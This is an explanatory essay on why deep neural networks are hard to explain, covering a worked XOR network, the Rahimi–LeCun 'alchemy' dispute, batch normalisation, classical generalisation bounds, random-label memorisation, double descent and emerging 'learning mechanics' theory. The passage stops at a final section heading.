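# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain: missing theory and the charge that they learn without explaining

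## What a deep network is and what it could mean to explain it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple calculating units. What it computes depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, normally sets these numbers by running through examples and making small corrections when the output is wrong. Such networks recognise speech, label photographs, translate between languages and, in the form of large language models, answer questions and write software. Building and training them is called deep learning, where "deep" refers to the number of layers.

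People often make two complaints about deep networks together. The first is that engineering has advanced faster than theory. Training works, but nobody has general principles for predicting when it will work or how well. The second, from cognitive science, is that a network learns which features go with which answers, while a person works out what lies behind them and can say why. Both complaints are about explanation, but in different senses of the word, and a network with only nine adjustable numbers is enough to show the difference between the two senses.

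### A network small enough to read

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds another number called its bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are called "hidden layers", though anyone with the weights can compute every value in them.

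The textbook example comes from Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, who follow an earlier book by Goodfellow and colleagues. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

> h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
>
> h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
>
> y = h1 − 2·h2

(Their output unit also has a ReLU, which makes no difference on these inputs.) The nine numbers are the two weights and the bias of each of the three units: 1, 1 and 0 for h1; 1, 1 and −1 for h2; and 1, −2 and 0 for the output. There are only four possible inputs, so it is easy to work through them all.

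| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called "exclusive or" (XOR). The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are 1. The second hidden unit is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, so it is 0 when both inputs are 1.

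XOR became a standard example because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with a yes-or-no output cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the square of possible inputs with a straight line, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The two "yes" cases, (0, 1) and (1, 0), sit at opposite corners of the square, and no straight line can separate them from the two "no" cases. The hidden layer moves both "yes" cases to the same point, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, where one straight line can separate them from the "no" cases. This is what people mean when they call a hidden layer a representation of the input.

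### How training sets the weights

Jurafsky and Martin stipulated these weights, but training has to find them using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. One possible loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, added up over the four rows. If the output weight on h2 is −1 instead of −2 and everything else stays the same, three rows still come out right because h2 is zero in them. The last row gives 2 − 1 = 1 where the answer should be 0, so the loss is 1.

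If we call that one weight w, the loss is (2 + w)². At w = −1 the slope is 2, so raising w increases the loss and lowering w reduces it. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to −1.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes w to −1.36 and the loss to about 0.41, and further steps bring w closer to −2 and the loss closer to zero. Real training adjusts every weight at once, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute all the slopes in one pass forward through the layers and one pass back.

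The procedure can also get stuck. If h2 has a bias of −3, its total is negative in all four rows, so it outputs zero and still does after any small change to its weights. Every slope that involves it is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, describe this trap and several others that do not depend on it. When they ran gradient descent on XOR from random starting weights, it solved the problem in 23% of runs with two hidden ReLU units and in 89% of runs with seven. Two units are enough for the task, and one cannot tell from the table above that the larger network would be so much easier to train.

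For XOR, the training set contains every possible input. In realistic tasks it contains only a tiny fraction of them, and the goal is generalisation, which means doing well on examples that were not used in training. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a small example, a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has a single hidden layer of 512 units and about 407,000 weights and biases. After training on 60,000 images, it classified 98.4% of them correctly, along with 97.0% of another 10,000 that it had not trained on. Gradient descent reduced the loss only on the 60,000 training images, so the good result on the other 10,000 still needs to be explained.

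### Four things that "explain it" can ask for

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science work on explanation, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On that definition, explaining a deep network requires knowing which question is being asked. Someone who demands that a deep network be explicable could be asking at least four different questions, which are easiest to see in the small network.

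A theory of deep learning would explain why training finds such weights. It would give general principles that predict what training will produce and how well the resulting network will perform. Even on XOR, such a theory would have several outcomes to explain. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units on XOR, each from a different random start. Only 296 reached nearly zero loss, and those fell into six types. With its inputs rewritten as −1 and +1, the network in the table belongs to a type found in 34 runs. Another type, found in 83 runs, works by subtraction. In the notation used here, its hidden units are max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), and its output is their sum.

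The subtracting network also gets all four rows right, but it computes a different function from the adding network. When both inputs are one half, the adding network outputs 1 and the subtracting one outputs 0. Both functions fit the four examples, so something else determines which one a given run learns. Whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. Here it includes the random start, the size of the steps and the shape of the network, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that other training set-ups would yield the same six types. Reading the nine numbers in a finished network does not explain why subtraction came up more than twice as often as the method in the table.

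In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about networks of every size. They write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and every slope at every step, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity.

Another kind of explanation, called mechanistic, gives the steps by which one trained network turns an input into an output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that it must identify the parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. In the table's network, one unit counts the inputs that are on, the other (h2) detects when both are on, and the output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. We can test this account by holding h2 at zero. It predicts that only the last row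 will then be wrong, with an output of 2, and this is what happens.

Being able to see a network's weights does not amount to such an account. For any network and input, one can trace all the arithmetic, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the straightforward explanation. The trace proves that the output is what it is, but it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. Even a small network can be hard to explain, as another example in *Feedforward Neural Networks* shows. The function "if x then y else z" can be built by hand from two hidden units, one that is on for "x and y" and one for "not x, and z". When the same network was trained on the task, it ended up with weights such as 2.47, −2.74, 3.62 and 4.01, and the chapter concedes that it is difficult to explain why they work. An explanation can still be found. The output is "yes"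 by default; the first hidden unit pushes it to "no" except when x is false and z is true; the second pushes it back to "yes" when x and y are both true. But working this out takes a fair amount of patience for eleven numbers, and another training run may well produce quite different ones.

A third question is whether the learner has grasped what produces its data. That requires a causal model, a representation from which one can answer questions about what would happen if something changed and what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the table describes a staircase light with a switch at each end, and people leave the switches up or down at random. Someone who understands the wiring can tell what will happen if they flip the lower switch now, and whether the light would have been on last night had nobody touched the upper one. The table could instead record two people's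 coin tosses as x1 and y, with a clerk setting x2 to 1 if the coins differ. The same rows would come up equally often, even though flipping a switch changes the light and altering the clerk's note doesn't turn a coin over.

Training on data from the staircase or from the coins would give the same networks, so the nine numbers cannot show which one the data came from. A person couldn't tell from the table alone either, though people rarely have only the table. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) have this kind of understanding in mind when they contrast pattern recognition with model-building in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. In their sense, a model is for explaining what one sees and imagining what could have happened but did not.

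Last, an explanation can be a self-report, the learner's own account of why it gave an answer. Such a report is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer. The small network cannot give one because it outputs only a single number, even though every weight in it can be inspected.

### Why one answer does not supply the others

These requests are independent. We fully understand how the network in the table works, but there is no training to explain, because two textbook authors wrote down its weights. Conversely, a good theory might predict the 23% and the 89% in the experiments of Świrszcz and colleagues without describing how any single network works.

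A learner can also have a causal model without being able to report how it reaches its answers, or give such a report without having a causal model. Lake and colleagues point out that infants expect objects to persist and to be solid. Infants therefore have some grasp of what lies behind the things they see, though they cannot describe it. A schoolchild who has memorised the XOR table can truthfully explain an answer of 1 by saying "I remembered that row", without knowing that there are any switches.

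A self-report also doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. People often give reasons, such as "I said the light was on because only one switch was up," without knowing anything about their own neurons. And a system can give a report that reveals nothing about its mechanism. Suppose we add a line of code to the small network, and the code prints "because exactly one input is on" whenever y is 1. That sentence is true of the inputs, but it would be equally true if we added the same line to the subtracting network, which reaches its answer by different steps.

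The complaint about missing theory concerns the training process. Simon and colleagues make it themselves when they grant that today's training methods come largely from trial and error. A perfect wiring diagram of one finished network would not answer it. The complaint from cognitive science is mainly about causal models. It rests on the view that human learning is a form of model-building, and a learner could satisfy it without saying anything. Popular versions tend to turn this into a claim about self-report, that people can tell you why they gave an answer because they understand, while networks can't because they match patterns. The two claims are easy to confuse because a person can "explain" either the light on the stairs or their own answer about it, and being good at one is weak evidence of being good at the other.

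*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a current model with a trillion weights, which anyone can download. For a model of that size, or even one with a few billion weights, the complete trace of one answer still exists but is far too long for anybody to take in. Language models on this scale can also now reply when asked why they gave an answer, and someone has to find out whether the reply is true.

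## The view that practice has outrun theory

In late 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for an old paper on a method called random features. Rahimi used his acceptance speech to criticise the field. In its best-known line, he said that machine learning has become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) gives his reasoning. Alchemists learned to work metals, make glass and prepare medicines, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and it took the Scientific Revolution to clear away their theories. Rahimi did not want systems that govern healthcare or shape public debate to rest on that kind of knowledge.

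Nobody in the dispute that followed doubted that deep learning works. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson sums up the charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) over another. This complaint is about the theory of training, as were the examples that caused most of the argument. Synced reports that Rahimi also worried about why a finished model gives one particular response, which a good theory of training might well leave unexplained.

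### A changed rounding rule

One example came from a colleague whose team's training had broken overnight after someone changed their software's default rounding method. Rahimi and Recht had to take back part of the story within days. In a follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explain that another colleague had found the cause. The team was using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes. A setting called β2, usually 0.999, determines how much of the old average to keep at each step. The new rounding rule turned 0.999 into 1, so nothing new entered the average. It stayed at its starting value of zero, and the program divided by zero.

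A rounding rule could do this. A number format that keeps eight binary digits, for example, cannot represent any number between 255/256, about 0.996, and 1. Cutting off the extra digits turns 0.999 into 0.996, which is a usable setting, while rounding to the nearest available number turns it into 1. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a bug in the software, not a flaw in the algorithm. They stood by two other cases, in which changing the order of a sum was enough to make gradient descent reach a very different solution. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a total that differs in the last digit.

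Rounding still causes trouble. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well. One program generates the attempts and another computes the corrections. Each can run in "compiled" mode, which reorganises the arithmetic for speed, or in ordinary "eager" mode. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, training was stable when both programs ran in the same mode. It was unstable when generation was compiled and the corrections were computed in eager mode, and switching generation to eager mode fixed it. No theory predicted this, but the researchers learned where to look for the cause by comparing the four combinations.

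### The steam engine and the street light

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the day after the speech in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built a device before its theory existed. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun attributed this to theorists' preference for simple phenomena, which leads them to take up a complicated one only after it has become useful. He compared blaming deep learning for its missing theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later founded its theory.

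LeCun also thought the criticism dangerous, because the same kind of criticism had earlier led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better proofs, even though the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

The steam-engine analogy is fair history, but it grants most of what Rahimi had asserted, because if deep learning is at the stage of Watt's engine, its theory is missing. The analogy only counts against concluding from the lack of theory that something is wrong with the practice. Rahimi and Recht replied that they had not meant to draw that conclusion. They wanted more effort put into justification without any reduction in invention, and by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like those of a physicist who isolates one cause at a time. Windows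 on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) also defends searching under the streetlight when the aim is to understand the terrain. Anyone who only wants the keys should search where they fell, but a study of the terrain can sensibly start with the part that is easiest to see.

Later in the exchange, Synced also reports, LeCun wrote that there may never be simple theorems specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. This possibility is more troubling than the steam engine comparison, because thermodynamics did eventually explain the steam engine.

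### Batch normalisation

Rahimi's speech also dwelt on batch normalisation, which most deep networks used by then. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) had introduced it in *Batch Normalization* as a way to speed up training. Rahimi had meant to add that it works amazingly well in practice but, according to the addendum, he panicked on stage and left this out.

Training usually goes through the examples in small groups called mini-batches. If a hidden unit's totals for a mini-batch of four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8 before the ReLU, batch normalisation subtracts their mean, 5, and divides by their standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It then multiplies these by one number and adds another. Training sets both numbers, so the network can undo the normalisation where that helps. With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in one-fourteenth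 as many training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalization, also explained why it worked. Each layer gets its inputs from the layers before it, so when training adjusts the earlier layers, the distribution of inputs to the later ones changes. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift". Holding the mean and spread of the inputs steady should reduce the shift and let the later layers learn faster.

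Most people accepted this explanation. ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* later used it as an example of speculation presented as explanation, because it reads like a statement of technical fact but its key terms are too vague for it to be true or false. Someone had to define those terms before the explanation could be tested.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, did so in two ways. They first treated the explanation as a claim about the mean and spread of each layer's inputs. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added random noise after every batch-normalisation layer. The noise had a different distribution at each training step, so the distribution of the later layers' inputs kept shifting. On the inventors' account, this should have removed the benefit of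 batch normalisation. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. It also trained much better than a network with no normalisation, even though its layer inputs were less stable. The same amount of noise prevented the unnormalised network from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues measured how much each layer's slopes changed after the layers below it were updated. A defender of the old explanation could say that this is the right thing to measure, rather than mean and spread, because an update to the earlier layers may spoil the correction that a later layer was about to make. With batch normalisation the slopes changed as much as without it, and often more. In 25-layer networks with no ReLUs, the slopes hardly changed without batch normalisation, while with it the old and new slopes were almost uncorrelated. The normalised networks still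 trained far better.

Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Gradient descent relies on the slope at the start of each step, so a large step can land somewhere worse if the slope changes sharply along the way. Early in training, the slope along the direction of a step was nearly a hundred times steadier with batch normalisation, which makes larger steps safe. Other ways of rescaling the totals, which do not keep the distributions steady, helped about as much. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against covariate shift but attributes the benefit instead to training being able to adjust the length and direction of a unit's weights separately.

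For three years, engineers relied on one of the field's most effective methods with a probably mistaken idea of why it worked. They could not have noticed this from their results, because the networks trained just as fast whichever explanation was true. This is the best single example in support of Rahimi's complaint, and the correction came from the kind of simple experiment that he and Recht had asked for.

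### Why training had no guarantee

The shape of the loss matters because theorists could not prove that gradient descent would find good weights. Their strongest guarantees were for convex losses. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. A convex loss has no valleys that bottom out above its lowest value, so small enough steps downhill lead towards that value.

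The XOR network of the previous section shows that neural networks lack this property. Swapping its two hidden units, together with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged, so the loss is still 0. Averaging the original and swapped parameters turns both hidden units into max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5) and both output weights into −0.5. The outputs for the four rows are then 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, where the right answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is 6.75. The loss is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at the two settings being averaged. Hidden units in larger networks can also be swapped, and the losses of those networks are generally not convex either.

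In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of three yes-or-no units. Computer scientists expect that no fast method can solve every instance of such a problem. Worst-case results like this have little bearing on the data people actually use, but they rule out a simple guarantee that training will always succeed.

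This is the background to LeCun's lost decade. LeCun recalls that neural networks had "no guarantees of convergence", and that researchers turned to convex methods, which had them. The networks mostly trained well anyway. *An Addendum to Alchemy* suggests that this is because practitioners keep adjusting an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can fit it. On this view, gradient descent has no special power, and people discard the networks on which it fails. Because of this selection, an optimiser that reduces training error faster can, oddly, give worse results on new examples.

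Rahimi and Recht had also shown a two-layer network on which gradient descent did not settle at a minimum. A colleague objected that the example's condition number, a measure of how unevenly a problem responds in different directions, was extreme at 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht tried again with 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

### The classical guarantee

Even a guarantee that training would reach zero loss would cover only the training examples. Statistical learning theory does offer a guarantee for new examples, and its simplest version takes a few lines.

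If one chooses a single classifier before looking at any data and then tests it on n examples drawn at random, its error rate on them estimates its true error rate, much as an opinion poll estimates a vote. The probability that the true rate exceeds the estimate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 50,000 examples, one can be 95% sure that the true rate is at most about half a percentage point higher than the estimate.

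Training breaks the condition that the choice comes first, because it uses the examples to pick the classifier. The way round this is to make the promise for every classifier that training could have picked. Call the set of them H and the number of them |H|. The probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most |H| times the probability for a single one, or |H|·exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to a small number δ, the risk one is prepared to take, and solve for ε. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

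> test error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where "test error" means the true error rate on new examples from the same source. The price of having a choice is the term ln|H|, which grows in proportion to the number of bits it takes to write a classifier down.

This calculation can be applied to a real network. For *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the image classifier Inception on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network has 1,649,402 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, they take 52,780,864 bits, so |H| is 2 to the power of 52,780,864 and ln|H| is about 36.6 million. Dividing by 2n, which is 100,000, gives about 366, and the square root of that is about 19. For a δ of 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which makes no visible difference.

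A bound of 19 on the gap is correct but uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The actual gap was about 0.14, since the network classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of the test images. Lowering the bound to 0.1 with the same number of images would require ln|H| to be 1,000, ignoring δ. The network would then have to be described in about 1,440 bits, the space taken up by 45 of its 1.6 million weights. Keeping all the weights would instead require about 1.8 billion training images.

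Theorists knew that this way of counting is crude, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and training may reach only a small and simple part of H. They also had subtler measures of how rich a set of functions is, and could hope that deep networks would be simple by one of them.

### Networks that memorise

Zhang and colleagues' famous experiment tests this hope. They replaced the label of every training image with one drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained the same networks in the same way. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can get the training set right only by memorising it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 10.

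| Network | Weights | True labels, training images | True labels, test images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
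| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than ordinary training, with no change to the settings. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started fitting them sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of thing.

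They also proved that memorising needs surprisingly few weights. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each, using 2n + d weights. To prove this, they order the examples along some direction and give each one a hidden unit that outputs zero for all earlier examples and a positive number for that example and all later ones. They then set the units' output weights in the same order, choosing each weight so that the network gives the right label for that unit's example. This doesn't change the network's output for earlier examples, because the unit outputs zero for them. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

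The two runs of the small Inception share their architecture, number of weights, training algorithm and its settings, but the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points in the first run and 90 in the second. Nothing that is the same in both runs can therefore explain, on its own, why the gap is small in the first. This rules out the number of weights as a sufficient explanation. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so the guarantee based on it places no useful limit on the gap. Uniform stability, another approach, measures how much the result of training can depend on any single example. Its definition does not depend on how the labels relate to the images, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

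*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why calling the networks "effectively" simple does not help. If training could reach only simple functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels, but the training error was close to zero.

Engineers discourage memorisation with regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. These help, but they are not the main reason that networks generalise. With both of these regularisers, the small Inception scored 89.05% on test images, about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, regularisers made a larger difference, raising the score from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even the lower score was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With two of its regularisers switched on, the ImageNet network still memorised 91% of the random labels. The small AlexNet was an exception, as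 it could no longer fit random labels once it had a penalty on large weights.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the data, or on which of the many fitting functions gradient descent tends to find. The leading candidate is a bias towards simple functions. Zhang and colleagues tested one version of this idea in linear models, where gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights overall. On handwritten digits, this fit had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but increased the overall size of the weights from about 220 to 390, which suggests that small weights are at best a small part of why these models do well on new data.

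### Bigger networks and better results

A loose guarantee could still be useful for comparing networks if it ranked them correctly, but the classical bound often ranks them in the wrong order. Each additional weight increases ln|H| and weakens the guarantee. This fits the old textbook advice to choose a medium-sized model, since one that is too small misses the pattern and one that is too large fits the noise.

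In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that the advice describes only part of how test error changes with model size. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe, peaking at about the size where the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called "double descent". They showed it in models including random features, the method for which Rahimi and Recht had won their award.

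A simple example suggests why the peak occurs where it does. Suppose there is one training example, whose only feature has the value 0.1, and the right answer is 1. The only weight that fits is 10, so if the feature rises to 0.2, the output doubles. If there is also a second feature, with the value 1, many pairs of weights fit, and the smallest pair is about 0.1 and 0.99. Raising the first feature to 0.2 then changes the output by only 1%. A model just large enough to fit its data can be left with extreme weights, while a larger one can fit the same data with smaller weights. The general-purpose guarantee failed to predict double descent, but Simon and colleagues note that simplified, linearised networks also show it, so theorists can study it with exact mathematics.

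Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, questioned the whole strategy behind the guarantee. The classical argument relies on uniform convergence, meaning that its bound covers every classifier in H at once. H can be much smaller than the set of all possible weights, and ideally it would contain only the classifiers that gradient descent produces from typical training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which, even with this ideal H, the bound stays close to 1 although the classifier makes almost no errors on new examples.

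In the simplest case, each example has a short part that reveals its label and a long part that is random noise. Gradient descent on a linear classifier in effect adds up the training examples, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. The learned weights therefore contain both the useful signal and the noise from every training example. This noise hardly affects the prediction on a new example, because two long random lists of numbers are almost uncorrelated.

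Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while leaving the labels and the signal unchanged, produces a new data set exactly as probable as the old one. But on each new example, the residue of the original noise in the classifier now favors the wrong label and outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets nearly all of the examples wrong. A guarantee that covers this classifier on every typical data set must also cover this one, where the classifier's error is almost 1 although its true error is almost 0. Shrinking H cannot avoid the problem, because H must at least contain the classifier that training produced.

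These cases are artificial, although Nagarajan and Kolter built a similar data set for a trained ReLU network. The argument also applies to only one type of proof, though a very common one. Some guarantees are well below 1. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed one for small networks that sort handwritten digits into two classes, but it covers a randomised version of the network, whose weights vary a little each time, rather than the trained network itself.

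### How much theory there is in 2026

Most of these results date from the 2010s or earlier, and the field has advanced since. But even Simon and colleagues, who argue in a 2026 paper that a theory is on its way, concede that training methods come largely from trial and error and that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. They add that networks still train and generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. One of their goals is a theory that would greatly reduce the need to tune training settings.

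They also cite LeCun's precedents, the steam engine and the aeroplane, but as a reason to work on the theory, since thermodynamics ended up explaining much more than engines. But they do not expect the new theory to be a repaired version of the classical bound. They put their hopes in research that mostly drops worst-case guarantees, where researchers try to predict what a typical training run will do.

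## The view that a theory of deep learning is taking shape

Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers at American universities and institutes, argued in April 2026 that a theory of deep learning is taking shape. They expect it to resemble mechanics, the physics of how forces move objects, and call it "learning mechanics". In training, the moving object is the whole list of weights, and the slopes of the loss act as the force. They see complexity as the obstacle, because billions of numbers all affect one another.

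Physicists had the same difficulty with gases and avoided it with the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing the path of any single molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise predict averages, such as the loss on new examples. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks would still have to explain how a particular trained network recognises a cat. Simon and colleagues compare that work to biology and their own to physics.

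They offer five kinds of evidence: small models with exact solutions, limits in which very large networks become simple, regularities in measurements, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between otherwise very different networks. They do not claim that these add up to a theory of a language model.

### Two weights with an exact solution

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit without a ReLU, and one output. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so all it can do is multiply by ab. Suppose the right multiplier is s and the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the steps of gradient descent are so small that training is in effect continuous, the weights change at these rates:

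> da/dt = b(s − ab)
>
> db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The rate of change of a² − b² is 2ab(s − ab) − 2ab(s − ab), which is zero, so two weights that start equal stay equal. As in physics, this conservation law comes from a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Larger networks with ReLUs have similar conserved quantities.

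Write u for the product ab. Its rate of change is (a² + b²)(s − u), and when a and b are equal, a² + b² is 2u. So

> du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The same equation describes a population that grows towards a ceiling. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u nears s. Starting from u0, the product reaches half of s at t = ln(s/u0 − 1)/(2s). With u0 = 0.01, this time is ln(299)/6 ≈ 0.95 for s = 3 and ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30 for s = 1.

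| Training time t | u when s = 3 | u when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 |

A network with many inputs and outputs has many patterns to learn, some strong and some weak. In 2014 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that if such a network has no ReLUs, its training can split into separate equations of this kind, one for each pattern, with s as the pattern's strength. This requires the inputs to be uncorrelated and the starting weights to line up with the task. The network then learns strong patterns first.

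This order might help with generalisation. Suppose the pattern with s = 3 is real and the one with s = 1 is an accident of the training examples. If training stops at t = 1.5, the network has learned 96% of the real pattern and only 17% of the accidental one. Simon and colleagues mention this separation of signal from noise as a hypothesis, which seems right, since a real pattern can also be weak.

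The order comes from depth. A single weight learning the same task would follow du/dt = s − u, and starting from zero it would reach half of s at t = 0.69 for every s. Smaller starting weights also widen the gap between the two half-way times, which become 1.72 and 4.61 when u0 is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

But without ReLUs, a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot even compute XOR. Experimenters often find that ordinary networks also learn simpler functions before more complicated ones, but the exact solutions do not apply to them. A few solvable models are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but each covers a special case.

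### Networks of infinite width

Theorists can also simplify a network by keeping its ReLUs but approximating its output as a straight-line function of the weights around their starting values. For a given input, each weight then changes the output at a fixed rate. For squared error and small steps, the result of training depends only on the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs. Its value is the sum, over all the weights, of the output's slope with respect to each weight at one input times the same slope at the other. The kernel measures how much a correction made for one example shifts the output for the other. Theorists have used the kernel and the data to accurately predict these models' average error on new examples.

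This approximation becomes exact for some infinitely wide networks, because the wider the network, the less each hidden unit has to change during training. Suppose the output adds up the values of 10,000 hidden units, each multiplied by 0.01, which is one over the square root of the width. This keeps the output moderate at the start, when the contributions are random and mostly cancel, but training can push them all in the same direction. Raising each unit's value by only 0.01 then raises the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is 1. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden layer stays as it was at its random start, and theorists call such training "lazy".

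Lazy networks are easy to analyse but leave out much of what makes deep learning interesting. In the two-weight example, the straight-line approximation replaces the factor 2u with its starting value of 0.02. Both patterns then reach half their strength at about t = 34, so the network no longer learns the strong one first. Lazy theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs, because real networks adapt their hidden layers to the task.

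The remedy was to multiply each unit by one over the width, here 0.0001, so that each unit has to change by 1 to have the same effect. In this "rich" regime, the hidden layer learns features of the data even at infinite width. Theorists describe the population of units by a distribution, as one might describe the speeds of molecules in a gas.

The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. The multiplier on the network's output determined whether it found the structure of the task or only fitted the answers. With a multiplier of 0.1, the 200 units grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell but the units hardly moved.

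Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, just as a grid of temperatures on a weather map approximates a continuous field. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that one could not get in any other way. It also isn't yet clear which infinite network to use, because there are two ways of scaling a network's layers as their number grows, and they lead to different solutions in realistic architectures.

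### The edge of stability

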